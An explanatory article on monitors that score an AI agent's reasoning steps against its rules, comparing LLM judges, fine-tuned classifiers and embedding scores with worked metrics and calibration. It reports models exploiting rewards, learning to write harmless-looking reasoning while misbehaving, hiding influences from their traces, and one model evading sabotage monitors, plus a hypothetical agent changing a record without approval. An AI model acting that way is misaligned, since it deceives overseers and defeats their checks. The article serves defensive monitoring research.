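# Language-model judges, fine-tuned classifiers and embedding scores as monitors of an AI agent's reasoning steps

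## What a step-level reasoning monitor is for

A step-level reasoning monitor is a system that reads what an AI agent writes while it works and scores each piece of that text for departures from the agent's rules. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. Most recent agents write out some reasoning before they answer or act, and this text is called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. The monitor is separate from the agent. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the monitor's purpose as detecting mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies so that automated safeguards or a human reviewer can step in.

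Monitoring a model's reasoning is a recent practice. Tamera Lanham suggested in a 2022 blog post that automated tools could scan a deployed model's reasoning for elements its overseers reject. A year later, Naihin and colleagues built a monitor that read both the "thoughts" and the actions of AutoGPT, an early agent, and found that the thoughts helped it catch unsafe behaviour. Stanford AI Lab includes both in its short history of the idea, and dates the phrase "CoT monitoring" to 2025 and the first production use to about a year after that. By December 2026, it was common to use a language model as the monitor and to show it the agent's actions, its reasoning or both, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*.

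A step is one unit of the trace that the monitor scores. Some studies score each sentence, some each paragraph, and some all the reasoning before one action. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short, tidy trace in which a model finds the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes six numbered steps, which work out the third side (13 cm) and then the perimeter (30 cm). An agent's trace is usually longer and messier, with tool calls between steps.

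The rules themselves are the agent's stated values: the written principles, policy or instructions that it should follow. Suppose a company gives its database agent the rule "never change a production record without the user's approval", where a production record is an entry in the live database. Two steps from such an agent might read:

- Step A: "The user has approved the change, so I will update the record."
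- Step B: "The user has not approved the change, but I will update the record."

The steps share most of their words. Step B breaks the rule, and step A follows it only if the user approved the action. A monitor that reads only the rule and the step can't tell whether the user approved, so it also needs the conversation.

Three kinds of monitor could do this job. An LLM judge is a general language model that receives the stated values and the step in a prompt and returns a verdict. A fine-tuned classifier is a smaller model trained on labelled examples to output a label or a probability. An embedding scorer turns texts into vectors (lists of numbers) and scores a step by its similarity to reference texts. With any of them, the agent may or may not wait for the result before it acts.

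### Why read the reasoning as well as the actions

In the example, the agent sends the same command to the database after either step. A monitor that sees only the command cannot distinguish the permitted change from the forbidden one. Step B reveals the violation before the record changes.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by 41 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, makes the general case for monitoring a model's reasoning. The paper notes that when models exploit a flaw in their reward, manipulate data or follow malicious instructions in a web page, the intention often appears in their reasoning trace, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". A monitor that detects this text can block the action, replace it with a safer one or send it for closer review.

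A model would write down something so incriminating partly because of how it is trained. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models mostly rewards the final result rather than the trace, so the trace is under less pressure than the answer to look harmless. The rest of Korbak and colleagues' argument distinguishes necessity from propensity.

Models have to write out some of their reasoning because of the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models. A Transformer produces each token (a word or part of a word) by passing information up through a stack of layers, and nothing travels back down within that pass. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it out as text and reads it in again. A long enough chain of serial reasoning therefore has to go through the trace, which serves as working memory. Models also learn from their training data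 to use words roughly as people do, so the authors expect a human to be able to follow the trace by default.

A model's propensity to write out its reasoning is a weaker basis for monitoring than a need to do so. Models often write out reasoning when they don't need to, and a monitor can use that reasoning for as long as the habit lasts.

Monitoring is weaker in the database example because updating one record doesn't take long planning, and the agent could send the command without mentioning approval in its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues concede that when a task does not require thinking out loud, monitoring can catch some misbehaviour, but a clean trace is not strong evidence of safety. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

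Most of the evidence suggests that giving a monitor the agent's reasoning helps in practice. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an ICML paper, found that monitors that read the chain of thought outperform monitors that see only actions in practical settings, and that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports an exception, a UK AISI simulation in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records of violations by another, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference, so these figures are weak evidence. One possible explanation is that a plausible justification led the monitor to pass a violation it would otherwise have flagged. AISI also warns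 that models from one family may share blind spots.

### What the trace can leave out

Every monitor of text has a limit that no improvement to the monitor removes: the trace may omit or misreport what drove the decision. Barez and colleagues call a trace faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and describes correctly how they led to the output. It need not list every internal computation. Their review collects several kinds of failure:

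- Turpin and colleagues rearranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option always sat in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, even to wrong answers, and never mentioned it in their reasoning.
- Arcuschin and colleagues documented silent corrections. A model may put the triangle's third side at 16, then add 13 a few lines later and get the right perimeter, with no word about the change.
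- Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. It combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table of approximate sums. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying digits.

A monitor that reads the text carefully could notice the wrong side length, because the numbers disagree. The lookup table does not appear in the text, so only tools that examine the model's internal activity can find it.

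Estimates of how often models leave out what influenced their answers depend heavily on the test. Chen and colleagues put the answer in the prompt as a hint and looked at cases where the model used it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. These are 2025 models, and the method probably overstates the problem. Zaman and Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarises Young's results for 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Their faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted the rate better than model size did.

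Bad decisions are also hard to catch at the step where they happen, because the written reasoning may show them late. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when nine open-weight models settled on an answer internally with when the answer appeared in the text. The two points often differed, most often because the model kept writing out reasoning after it had settled on its answer. The models were fairly small and the tasks were benchmark questions, so it is unclear how far this finding applies to agents. If it does apply, a flag on step 30 may concern a choice that the agent made at step 12.

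A monitor can tolerate some unfaithfulness because it doesn't need the whole causal explanation, only the part that shows the violation, in words it can understand. Researchers call this property monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two parts of it, legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed for the answer). *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work in which models appeared faithful but were still hard to monitor because they left out key factors. For example, an agent that wrote "The address in this record is out of date, so I will correct it" would be telling the truth but omitting the only fact that matters to the rule.

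Korbak and colleagues called monitorability fragile and named the pressures that could reduce it. The most obvious is training on the trace itself. When Baker and colleagues rewarded a model partly on a chain-of-thought monitor's verdict, it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and kept misbehaving. Korbak and colleagues also worried that longer reinforcement learning might make the trace less readable as English, and that new architectures might do more of their reasoning without text.

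Some of this decline is now visible. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with more control over its chain of thought and less tendency to put incriminating information there. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Those results come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which runs information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more serial computation before any text appears. The safety researchers it quoted worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design further. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability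 across the model lifecycle?*, expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale, though they call their two measures imperfect proxies. Taylor and colleagues, who test models before release, also find that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

### How to count a monitor's mistakes

Even when the trace accurately reflects the agent's reasoning, a monitor misses some bad steps and flags some acceptable ones. The table compares one hypothetical monitor's results on a test set where half the steps are bad with its results in ordinary use, where 1 step in 1,000 is bad.

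| | Balanced test (2,000 steps) | Ordinary use (100,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad steps flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Bad steps missed | 100 | 10 |
| Acceptable steps flagged | 10 | 999 |
| Acceptable steps passed | 990 | 98,901 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |

Recall is the share of bad steps the monitor catches, here 900 of 1,000 or 90 of 100. The false-negative rate is the share of bad steps it misses. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable steps it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

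Nothing about the monitor changes between the two columns. Precision collapses because acceptable steps now outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, and 1% of a very large number swamps 90% of a small one. If *p* is the share of steps that are bad, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* = 0.001, *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.01, precision is about 8%, so a reviewer opens roughly twelve flags to find one real violation. Catching every bad step would raise precision only to 9%. At 90% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the flags to be correct. An F1 score from a balanced benchmark is therefore of little use for predicting precision in deployment without the false-positive rate.

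AUROC avoids the problem of rarity in a different way, because it does not depend on the share of bad steps. It is the probability that a random bad step scores as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, with ties counted as half; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Many monitors output a score and need a threshold above which a step is flagged, but AUROC can be calculated without choosing one. Suppose two bad steps score 0.9 and 0.4, and three acceptable ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad step scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. But AUROC also reflects how well a monitor ranks steps at false-positive rates too high to tolerate in use, so a monitor with an impressive AUROC can still be useless at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

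How much a false alarm matters depends on what follows it. Korbak and colleagues note that a high false-positive rate may be acceptable if the system merely asks the agent to try the step again. OpenAI also accepts some false alarms in its own monitoring, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. A cheap first screen aims to catch as much as possible, and later layers look more closely. False alarms are a bigger problem when people have to review them. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false.

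False alarms also add up over a run. If a monitor has a 1% false-positive rate and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 40 acceptable steps is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Real errors are probably not independent, so the true figure is likely lower. A monitor that misreads the word "override" will misread it each time the agent repeats it, so the same number of false flags would fall in fewer runs.

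Repetition can also help the monitor, since an agent that mentions its plan in three separate steps gives the monitor three chances to catch it. All of these calculations depend on the size of a step. If the same 40-step run is split into 400 sentences and the false-alarm rate stays at 1% per unit, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 98%.

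## How each kind of monitor scores a step

The monitors differ mainly in how developers give them the rules. An LLM judge gets the rules in its prompt, a fine-tuned classifier learns them from labelled examples, and an embedding scorer has only the texts its developer chose for comparison. This affects what input each monitor needs, how it computes a score, and how much work it takes to change the rules.

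### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no training, so most of the design work goes into the prompt. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, describe one in detail. Their monitor looks for errors of reasoning, not breaches of values, but the same structure would serve for either. It cuts the trace at blank lines, so a step is roughly a paragraph, and it calls the judge once per step. The prompt has five parts:

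- a role, that of an expert who checks reasoning, which the authors included to make the judge less lenient;
- definitions of nine kinds of error, such as a missing constraint, a contradiction or a drift away from the goal;
- the original problem and every step so far, in JSON (a standard format for structured data);
- the required output, also in JSON: whether the step contains an error, which kind, a confidence between 0 and 1, a quotation of the faulty passage and a short explanation;
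- two rules against false alarms, which tell the judge to assess only the current step and to ignore guesses and questions.

For an agent with stated values, the written policy would replace the list of errors, and the history would include the user's messages and the results of tool calls. The rule about guesses would still be useful, because an agent that writes "Could I update the record without asking?" and then decides against it has not violated the policy. However, the rule also means that the monitor flags nothing until the agent commits to an action.

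Listing the kinds of error in the prompt seems to help, though how much depends on the judge. When Wang and colleagues left out the list, the share of faulty traces in which Gemini-3-Flash found the first bad step fell from 87% to 63%, while GPT-4o's share fell only from 69% to 66%. A policy that names concrete violations would probably work better than one that asks the agent to "act responsibly", but that is an inference from a test on logical errors.

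A judge's score can also depend on how much history the judge receives. Wang and colleagues' judge receives all the earlier steps. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) includes a judge that receives either the current step alone or the current step and up to two before it. If the user approves a change at step 3 and the agent makes it at step 20, neither of these shorter windows contains the approval.

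The simplest verdict is a single token. The judge answers "unsafe" or "safe", and because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the developer can turn the answer into a score:

score = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe)).

This works only if the model's provider makes the token probabilities available. Otherwise the developer can ask the judge for its confidence, as Wang and colleagues do, or put the same question to it several times and count how often it answers "unsafe". The developer can set a threshold on any of these numbers, raising it to get fewer false alarms or lowering it to miss fewer violations. The judge in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* returns only the word, without a score, so the developer can shift that balance only by rewording the prompt.

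Many judges write some reasoning before the verdict, which takes longer and costs more. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) keeps this reasoning short. Its prompt contains the task and one step, and asks for an analysis of at most about 50 tokens, followed by a yes or no and a brief reason. In the database example, a judge could use the analysis to find the relevant rule, look for the user's approval and compare the two. Writing the reasoning first makes the token score less informative, because once the judge has written "the user did not approve this", the word "unsafe" is almost certain to follow, however doubtful the analysis was. Running the judge several times then gives a better idea of its uncertainty.

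Judges also sometimes return output the monitor can't parse. In *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, Sarkar (2026) asked a 120-billion-parameter model whether financial promotions complied with two UK principles, and 7–16% of its answers on the main test set were malformed JSON. Sarkar excluded these from the judge's results, but a live monitor has to treat an unreadable answer as a flag, a pass or a reason to ask again.

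### Fine-tuned classifiers

The smallest classifiers are usually encoders, networks that read a whole text and convert it into vectors instead of writing more text. A classification head is a small layer on top that turns one of those vectors, *h*, into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights *w*, the constant *b* and the encoder until *p* is high for steps with the label and low for the rest.

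Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, give a recipe that others could copy. Their agents operate a computer through its screen, and a small, cheap model does most of the work. Two monitors read its reasoning and actions. One detects when the agent is stuck and brings in a larger model. The other detects milestones, points at which a larger model should check progress. Neither looks for violations of values, but the training procedure would be much the same:

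1. Run the agent on randomly generated tasks and keep 300 trajectories (complete records of a run).
2. Have GPT-5.2 label the steps of each trajectory in five separate runs. A step counts as positive if at least three runs pick it out and negative if none do. Drop the steps that only one or two runs pick out.
3. Give the classifier the current step and up to five preceding ones, to a maximum of 2,048 tokens. The milestone monitor also receives the task description.
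4. Add a classification head to ModernBERT-base, an encoder with 149 million parameters, and train for five passes over 80% of the data. Errors on the rarer label count for more, in inverse proportion to its frequency.
5. Test on the other 20%.

The stuck monitor reached an F1 of 91.5% and the milestone monitor 62.0%. Separate GPT-5.2 labelling runs agreed with the labels at 92.7% for stuck detection and 77.1% for milestones, so the small encoder nearly matched its teacher on stuck detection, the easier task. The milestone monitor's accuracy was 94.1%, much higher than its F1, because most steps are not milestones and accuracy counts every one that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged.

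These results probably overstate performance somewhat. The reported version of each model is the one with the best F1 on the test split, and ambiguous steps seem to have been excluded from the test data as well as the training data. The labels are also GPT-5.2's judgments, not a human's. The milestone result may be the better guide for detecting value violations, because violations, like milestones, are rare and depend on the goal. An agent that is stuck, by contrast, repeats itself, which is visible in a few lines of text.

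To adapt the recipe, a developer would put the stated values in the labelling prompt. GPT-5.2 would use that prompt to label thousands of steps, and the encoder would be trained on those labelled steps without being given the values. For a rule about approval, the developer would also have to add the user's messages to the encoder's input, because Wei and colleagues' window contains only the agent's reasoning and actions.

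The alternative to an encoder is a generative guard model, a small language model fine-tuned to write verdicts. *ReasoningShield* (2025) describes one that reads a question and a reasoning trace, then writes an analysis and a judgment. The model first learns, through supervised fine-tuning, to reproduce the analysis and judgment for about 4,000 examples whose labels had consensus. It then trains on about 3,000 hard examples with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a better answer relative to a worse one.

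A guard that judges whole trajectories well may still judge single steps poorly. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that AgentDoG, a four-billion-parameter guard, scored higher than its untuned base model on whole trajectories but lower on individual steps. *StepGuard*'s own model, which is the same size, was trained on step-level judgments, as were the models in *StepSafe* (2026), which assess each proposed action before it runs. The *StepSafe* method scores several of the monitor's responses to the same history against one another and balances safe steps with steps that call for intervention. It also derives rules from the monitor's false alarms, and a teacher uses these rules to correct the monitor.

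Guards can learn to answer with or without reasoning first. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) used a strong model to write reasoning for existing safety datasets, and a small, filtered part of the result was enough to train compact guards that work in both modes. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) questions whether the reasoning changes the answer. It argues that because the training examples contain reasoning that supports the correct label, the guard learns to write reasoning that supports whatever answer it would have given from the input alone. Its answer after reasoning is therefore almost always the same, even when that answer is wrong. This argument is about guards trained in this way for content moderation. It is weaker for a general reasoning model that has to search a long history for the user's approval.

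### Embedding scores

The embedding model that produces the vectors, typically of several hundred numbers each, makes texts on similar subjects point in similar directions. For vectors *u* and *v*, cosine similarity is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

where ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*. The simplest monitors compare this with a constant. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) audits software that does so, and the nine such checks its authors read closely had thresholds anywhere from 0.30 to 0.95. One was a guard in a production system that decided whether a rewritten instruction was still the same instruction. It computed 1 − cosine and used a threshold of 0.4.

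What the score means depends on the reference text. One choice is the task itself, which gives a distance from the starting point:

*s*ₜ = 1 − cos(*x*ₜ, *x*₀).

In a reasoning monitor, *x*ₜ would be the embedding of step *t* and *x*₀ the embedding of the task. The formula comes from Or (2026), *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems*, where *x*ₜ is an internal state that the system updates with embeddings of the passages it retrieves. In 120 question-answering episodes, Or sent queries from other questions to the search tool from step 5 onward. Systems without a recovery mechanism adapted to the irrelevant passages, so their state soon matched the incoming evidence again but stayed far from the original question. This is a good reason to compare each step with the task rather than with the previous step. Or (2026) used the score only to analyse the runs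 afterwards.

A more basic problem with using distance from the task to monitor values is that the formula doesn't include the values. An agent can break a rule while staying on topic, as in step B, or go off topic for a good reason, such as reading an error log.

Another proposal compares the agent with its own past. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, suggest it for banks, which must monitor the models they use. The bank collects reasoning traces from an agent during validation, embeds each whole trace and averages the vectors into a reference *g*, which the authors call the Golden Path. For the riskiest agents they ask for at least 500 traces, and for every agent human reviewers must approve at least 10% of the sample. In use, the monitor averages the 100 most recent traces into *p*ₜ and computes

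*D*ₜ = 1 − cos(*g*, *p*ₜ).

The threshold comes from a bootstrap, a method that estimates chance variation by resampling. The monitor draws one sample of 500 validation traces and another of 100, both at random with repeats allowed, and measures the distance between their averages. It repeats this 1,000 times and sets the threshold at the distance that only 5% of the repetitions exceed. The sample sizes have to match those used in monitoring because an average of 100 traces is noisier than an average of 500. A common shortcut, splitting the validation traces into two equal halves, set the threshold so low that about 90% of normal high-risk agents exceeded it. An agent with a result between 1 and 1.5 times the threshold goes to human review, and one with a higher result is taken out of service.

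Narayanan and Nagaraj tested this only in simulation. They generated random vectors for 17 imaginary agents and shifted the vectors of seven by a large amount. The monitor flagged only those seven, which is evidence that the statistics work when drift takes that form. But no language model wrote any reasoning in the test, so it doesn't show whether real misbehaviour shifts embeddings in the same way.

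The score also can't detect a single bad step, or even a single bad trace. In an idealised case where 99 of the last 100 traces match the Golden Path exactly and one is unrelated to it, *D*ₜ is about 0.00005. The thresholds for high-risk agents in the simulation were around 0.02. About 17 of the 100 traces would have to be unrelated to the path, with their embeddings all pointing the same way, to reach that threshold. The method could show that an agent's behaviour has changed over weeks, but it would not stop a single forbidden database update.

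The remaining formula does bring in the values, by way of examples. The developer writes some texts that satisfy a principle and some that violate it. Sarkar scores a new text *x* as

ρ(*x*) = σ(mean similarity to the satisfying examples − mean similarity to the violating examples).

A score above 0.5 means that *x* is closer on average to the examples that comply. If a principle has several parts, each part gets its own examples, and the overall score is a weighted average of the parts' scores. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) uses a similar formula without the sigmoid. It averages only the closest matches and labels the result aligned, neutral or deviating. *Nautilus Compass* scores the prompts that users send to a coding agent, and Sarkar's texts were financial promotions, so neither method was applied to an agent's reasoning.

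An advantage of the method is that anyone can trace a verdict to its causes by removing an example and recomputing the score. The change in the score is exactly what that example contributed. An LLM judge can write an explanation, but that explanation may not match what produced the verdict.

The embedding scores tend to bunch together. Cosine similarities can differ by at most 2, so the sigmoid stays between 0.12 and 0.88. In practice the range is narrower, because most texts on one subject are about equally similar to both sets of examples. With MiniLM, a small embedding model, Sarkar's raw scores ran only from 0.476 to 0.522, which implies that the difference in mean similarity never exceeded 0.1 in either direction.

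None of these scores is trained on labelled steps, unlike a classifier built on embeddings. That classifier would keep the embedding model fixed, take its vector *x* for each step and learn weights for *p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*). If a few of the vector's several hundred numbers track whether a sentence says "approved" or "not approved", training can give them most of the weight, whereas cosine similarity cannot give them extra weight. There seems to be no published test of this on agents' reasoning text. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tests the closest equivalent, a linear probe of the same form whose input is the reasoning model's internal activations instead of an embedding of the text. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be unsafe better than any of the paper's monitors that read the text. This result may not carry over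 to embeddings, because activations can contain information the model never wrote down.

### Turning raw scores into probabilities

A score of 0.9 means different things from a judge, a classifier and an embedding scorer, and it need not mean a 90% chance of a violation from any of them. A monitor is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that about 90% of the steps it scores at 0.9 are violations. Wei and colleagues call their encoders' outputs calibrated but don't describe calibrating them. Giving extra weight to the rarer label would by itself tend to push that label's scores too high.

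Platt scaling is a common correction. It passes the raw score *r* through a sigmoid with two adjustable numbers:

*p* = σ(*ar* + *b*).

The developer fits *a* and *b* on labelled steps not used in training, choosing the values that make the observed labels most likely. With *a* = 8 and *b* = −5, for instance, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 27% and a raw score of 0.9 becomes 90%. As long as *a* is positive, the order of the steps stays the same, so Platt scaling doesn't change AUROC and can't fix poor ranking.

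The usual measure of success is expected calibration error. Cases are grouped by score, and the error is the average gap between a group's mean score and its actual share of positives, weighted by group size. Sarkar's LLM judge started at 0.22–0.27, partly because its stated confidences clustered at the extremes, and Platt scaling reduced this to 0.04–0.10. In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) cut the error about 6.5-fold, to 0.013, in a monitor that reads an agent's planned tool calls. They also tried isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never falls as the raw score rises, but preferred Platt scaling because they had only 60 calibration cases and a more flexible curve might have fitted noise.

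Sarkar's calibration failed with MiniLM because the raw scores carried too little information for a two-parameter fit on 20 scenarios to correct. The fit gave a slope *a* of about −773, which is so steep that a difference of 0.01 in the raw score changes even odds to more than 2,000 to 1. The negative sign means that texts closer to the compliant examples were rated less likely to comply.

Like precision, calibration depends on how common violations are. If the developer calibrates on a balanced set but only 1 step in 1,000 is a violation in ordinary use, a reported 90% chance of a violation corresponds to an actual chance of about 0.9%. Correcting for the lower rate means dividing the reported odds of 9 to 1 by 999.

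Accurate probabilities make the threshold easier to choose. If a missed violation is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag any step with more than a 1% chance of being a violation. A threshold can also determine when to ask the user. When exactly one critical rule fires in Hossain and colleagues' system, the system blocks the plan if the calibrated risk is 0.75 or more and otherwise asks the user to confirm it.

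### Steps A and B under each monitor

The database agent's rule was "never change a production record without the user's approval". Suppose the user wrote "Yes, go ahead" before step A ("The user has approved the change, so I will update the record"), but had not replied before step B ("The user has not approved the change, but I will update the record"). The numbers in this table are illustrative.

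| Monitor and score | Step A | Step B |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, score for "unsafe" | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Encoder classifier, probability of a violation | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Embedding distance from the task | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Embedding similarity to examples, raw score for compliance | 0.513 | 0.498 |
| The same after Platt scaling, probability of a violation | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The judge receives the rule, the conversation and the step. For step B, it gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.93 and "safe" 0.02, with the rest spread over other tokens. Dividing 0.93 by the sum of those two probabilities, 0.95, gives a score of 0.98. The classifier's head computes 2.2 for step B and −1.8 for step A, which the sigmoid turns into 0.90 and 0.14. A real classifier's performance would depend on whether its training data included enough pairs like this one, in which a single "not" reverses the label.

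Distance from the task barely separates the steps, since both are about updating the record. For the score based on examples, suppose step A has a mean similarity of 0.71 to the satisfying examples and 0.66 to the violating ones, while step B has 0.69 and 0.70. The differences are 0.05 and −0.01, which the sigmoid turns into 0.513 and 0.498. Platt scaling with *a* = −60 and *b* = 30.3 converts these to 0.39 and 0.61. Here *a* is negative because the raw score measures compliance and the output is the chance of a violation. At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor would flag step B and pass step A. Real embeddings may not put the two steps in the right order. On Sarkar's promotions, three off-the-shelf embedding models did no better than chance. The Golden Path method has no row because it doesn't score single steps.

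If the user had never replied and the agent had written step A anyway, the text of the step would be the same but its claim would be false. A judge with the full conversation can detect that no approval exists. An encoder can detect this only if its input includes the user's messages and its training included false claims of approval. An embedding scorer that reads the step alone returns the same score as before.

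### When the stated values change

Suppose the company decides that approval must now come from a manager. With an LLM judge, the developer edits one line of the prompt, and the new rule applies from the next step. But the threshold and the Platt coefficients were set under the old rule, so the developer should check them against a new set of labelled steps.

A fine-tuned encoder needs new labels and new training when the policy changes. With Wei and colleagues' recipe, the developer could keep the 300 trajectories and have a language model relabel them under the new policy. At five runs per trajectory, that takes 1,500 labelling runs. This works only if the old trajectories contain the relevant situations. If no manager appears in any of them, the agent has to produce new ones. Generative guards can be more flexible when the policy is part of their input. The training data for *Safety Through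 Reasoning* includes conversations in which the guard must enforce a particular list of permitted topics, to help it adapt to unseen policies. Such a guard might need only a new prompt, at least for rules that resemble the ones in its training.

When a rule changes, the developer has to replace the reference texts for Sarkar's score and refit the calibration. For example, "The user has approved the change, so I will update the record" moves from the satisfying examples to the violating ones. A Golden Path would need new traces, because reviewers approved the old ones under the old rule and an agent that kept following that rule would show no drift. Narayanan and Nagaraj also require a new Golden Path whenever the agent's underlying model changes, even if the rules don't, and they would suspend the agent until the new path is ready. Distance from the task needs no update because it doesn't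 use the stated values.

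## Head-to-head comparisons of detection quality

To compare monitors fairly, researchers must run them on the same reasoning text and score them against the same labels. Chan and colleagues did this with prompted models, several fine-tuned classifiers, a group of human readers and the activation probe described earlier. The models, classifiers and people that read the text all did badly, though this was partly due to the traces themselves.

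### Predicting the final answer

Chan and colleagues sent harmful requests to open-weight reasoning models. Fine-tuning on maths and science problems had weakened these models' safety training, so they complied with many of the requests. Each monitor received the request and the reasoning trace and predicted whether the final answer would be safe (a refusal) or unsafe.

To get more examples from each trace, the researchers cut it off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from there. Each benchmark's automated evaluator then labelled the answers, so a trace of 20 sentences gave 20 labelled examples.

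The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for monitors of s1.1-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on traces of about 500 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano received only instructions, while the encoder, a large version of ModernBERT, learned from labelled traces. The harmfulness classifiers are the benchmarks' own evaluators, which predict an unsafe answer whenever they classify the trace as harmful.

| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
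|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder (ModernBERT) | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| Prompted GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Harmfulness classifiers | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Linear probe on activations | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| Calling every answer safe | 43 | 39 | 50 |

F1 here measures how well a monitor identifies safe answers, not how well it catches bad steps. Safe answers made up roughly 27%, 24% and 33% of the three sets. If *p* is that share, a monitor that labels every answer safe has a recall of 1 and a precision of *p*, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). The last row gives this value for each set. The encoder barely beat this monitor on StrongReject and scored below it on SORRY-Bench.

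These results don't establish whether LLM judges detect better than encoders. GPT-4.1-nano beat the encoder by 8.5 points on StrongReject and 19 on SORRY-Bench, but trailed it by 10 on HarmBench. The encoder's score on SORRY-Bench was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 11 points across five random seeds. GPT-4.1-nano is a small 2025 model, much weaker than the judges a developer could use now.

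In a smaller test with 60 cases, Chan and colleagues put 100 labelled examples in the prompt of a stronger judge, GPT-4.1, but it still scored below a probe trained on the same examples. Seven computer science graduate students also scored below the probe. The students who had studied the labelled examples did worse than those who had not, and interviews suggested that they had picked up on irrelevant cues such as the length of the trace.

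The reasoning traces were often misleading about the final answer. In one trace, s1.1 wrote that a request about smuggling drugs was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave instructions anyway. A monitor that interpreted this trace perfectly would predict a refusal and get the case wrong. In other cases, a model works through harmful details and then refuses. A monitor of the model's values might be right to flag such a trace, but this test counts the flag as an error. The low scores therefore partly reflect how poorly these traces predict the answer.

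Scoring the trace paragraph by paragraph made almost no difference for s1.1-7B. When the harmfulness classifiers judged each paragraph separately, and a single unsafe paragraph marked the whole trace as unsafe, F1 fell from 51.8 to 51.3 on StrongReject, stayed at 52.0 on SORRY-Bench and rose from 58.7 to 58.8 on HarmBench. A majority vote gave identical figures, perhaps because traces this short contain few paragraphs. But with the 14-billion-parameter version, majority voting cut F1 on StrongReject from 46.8 to 37.7.

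The probe shows that a better signal existed, but only a monitor with access to the model's internals can use it. A company that runs its agent through another firm's API normally sees only the text. The probe is easy to train, and 50 examples were enough for it to work. It also gave some warning before the trace was complete. Its F1 rose from about 50 with none of the reasoning visible to between 75 and 80 with all of it.

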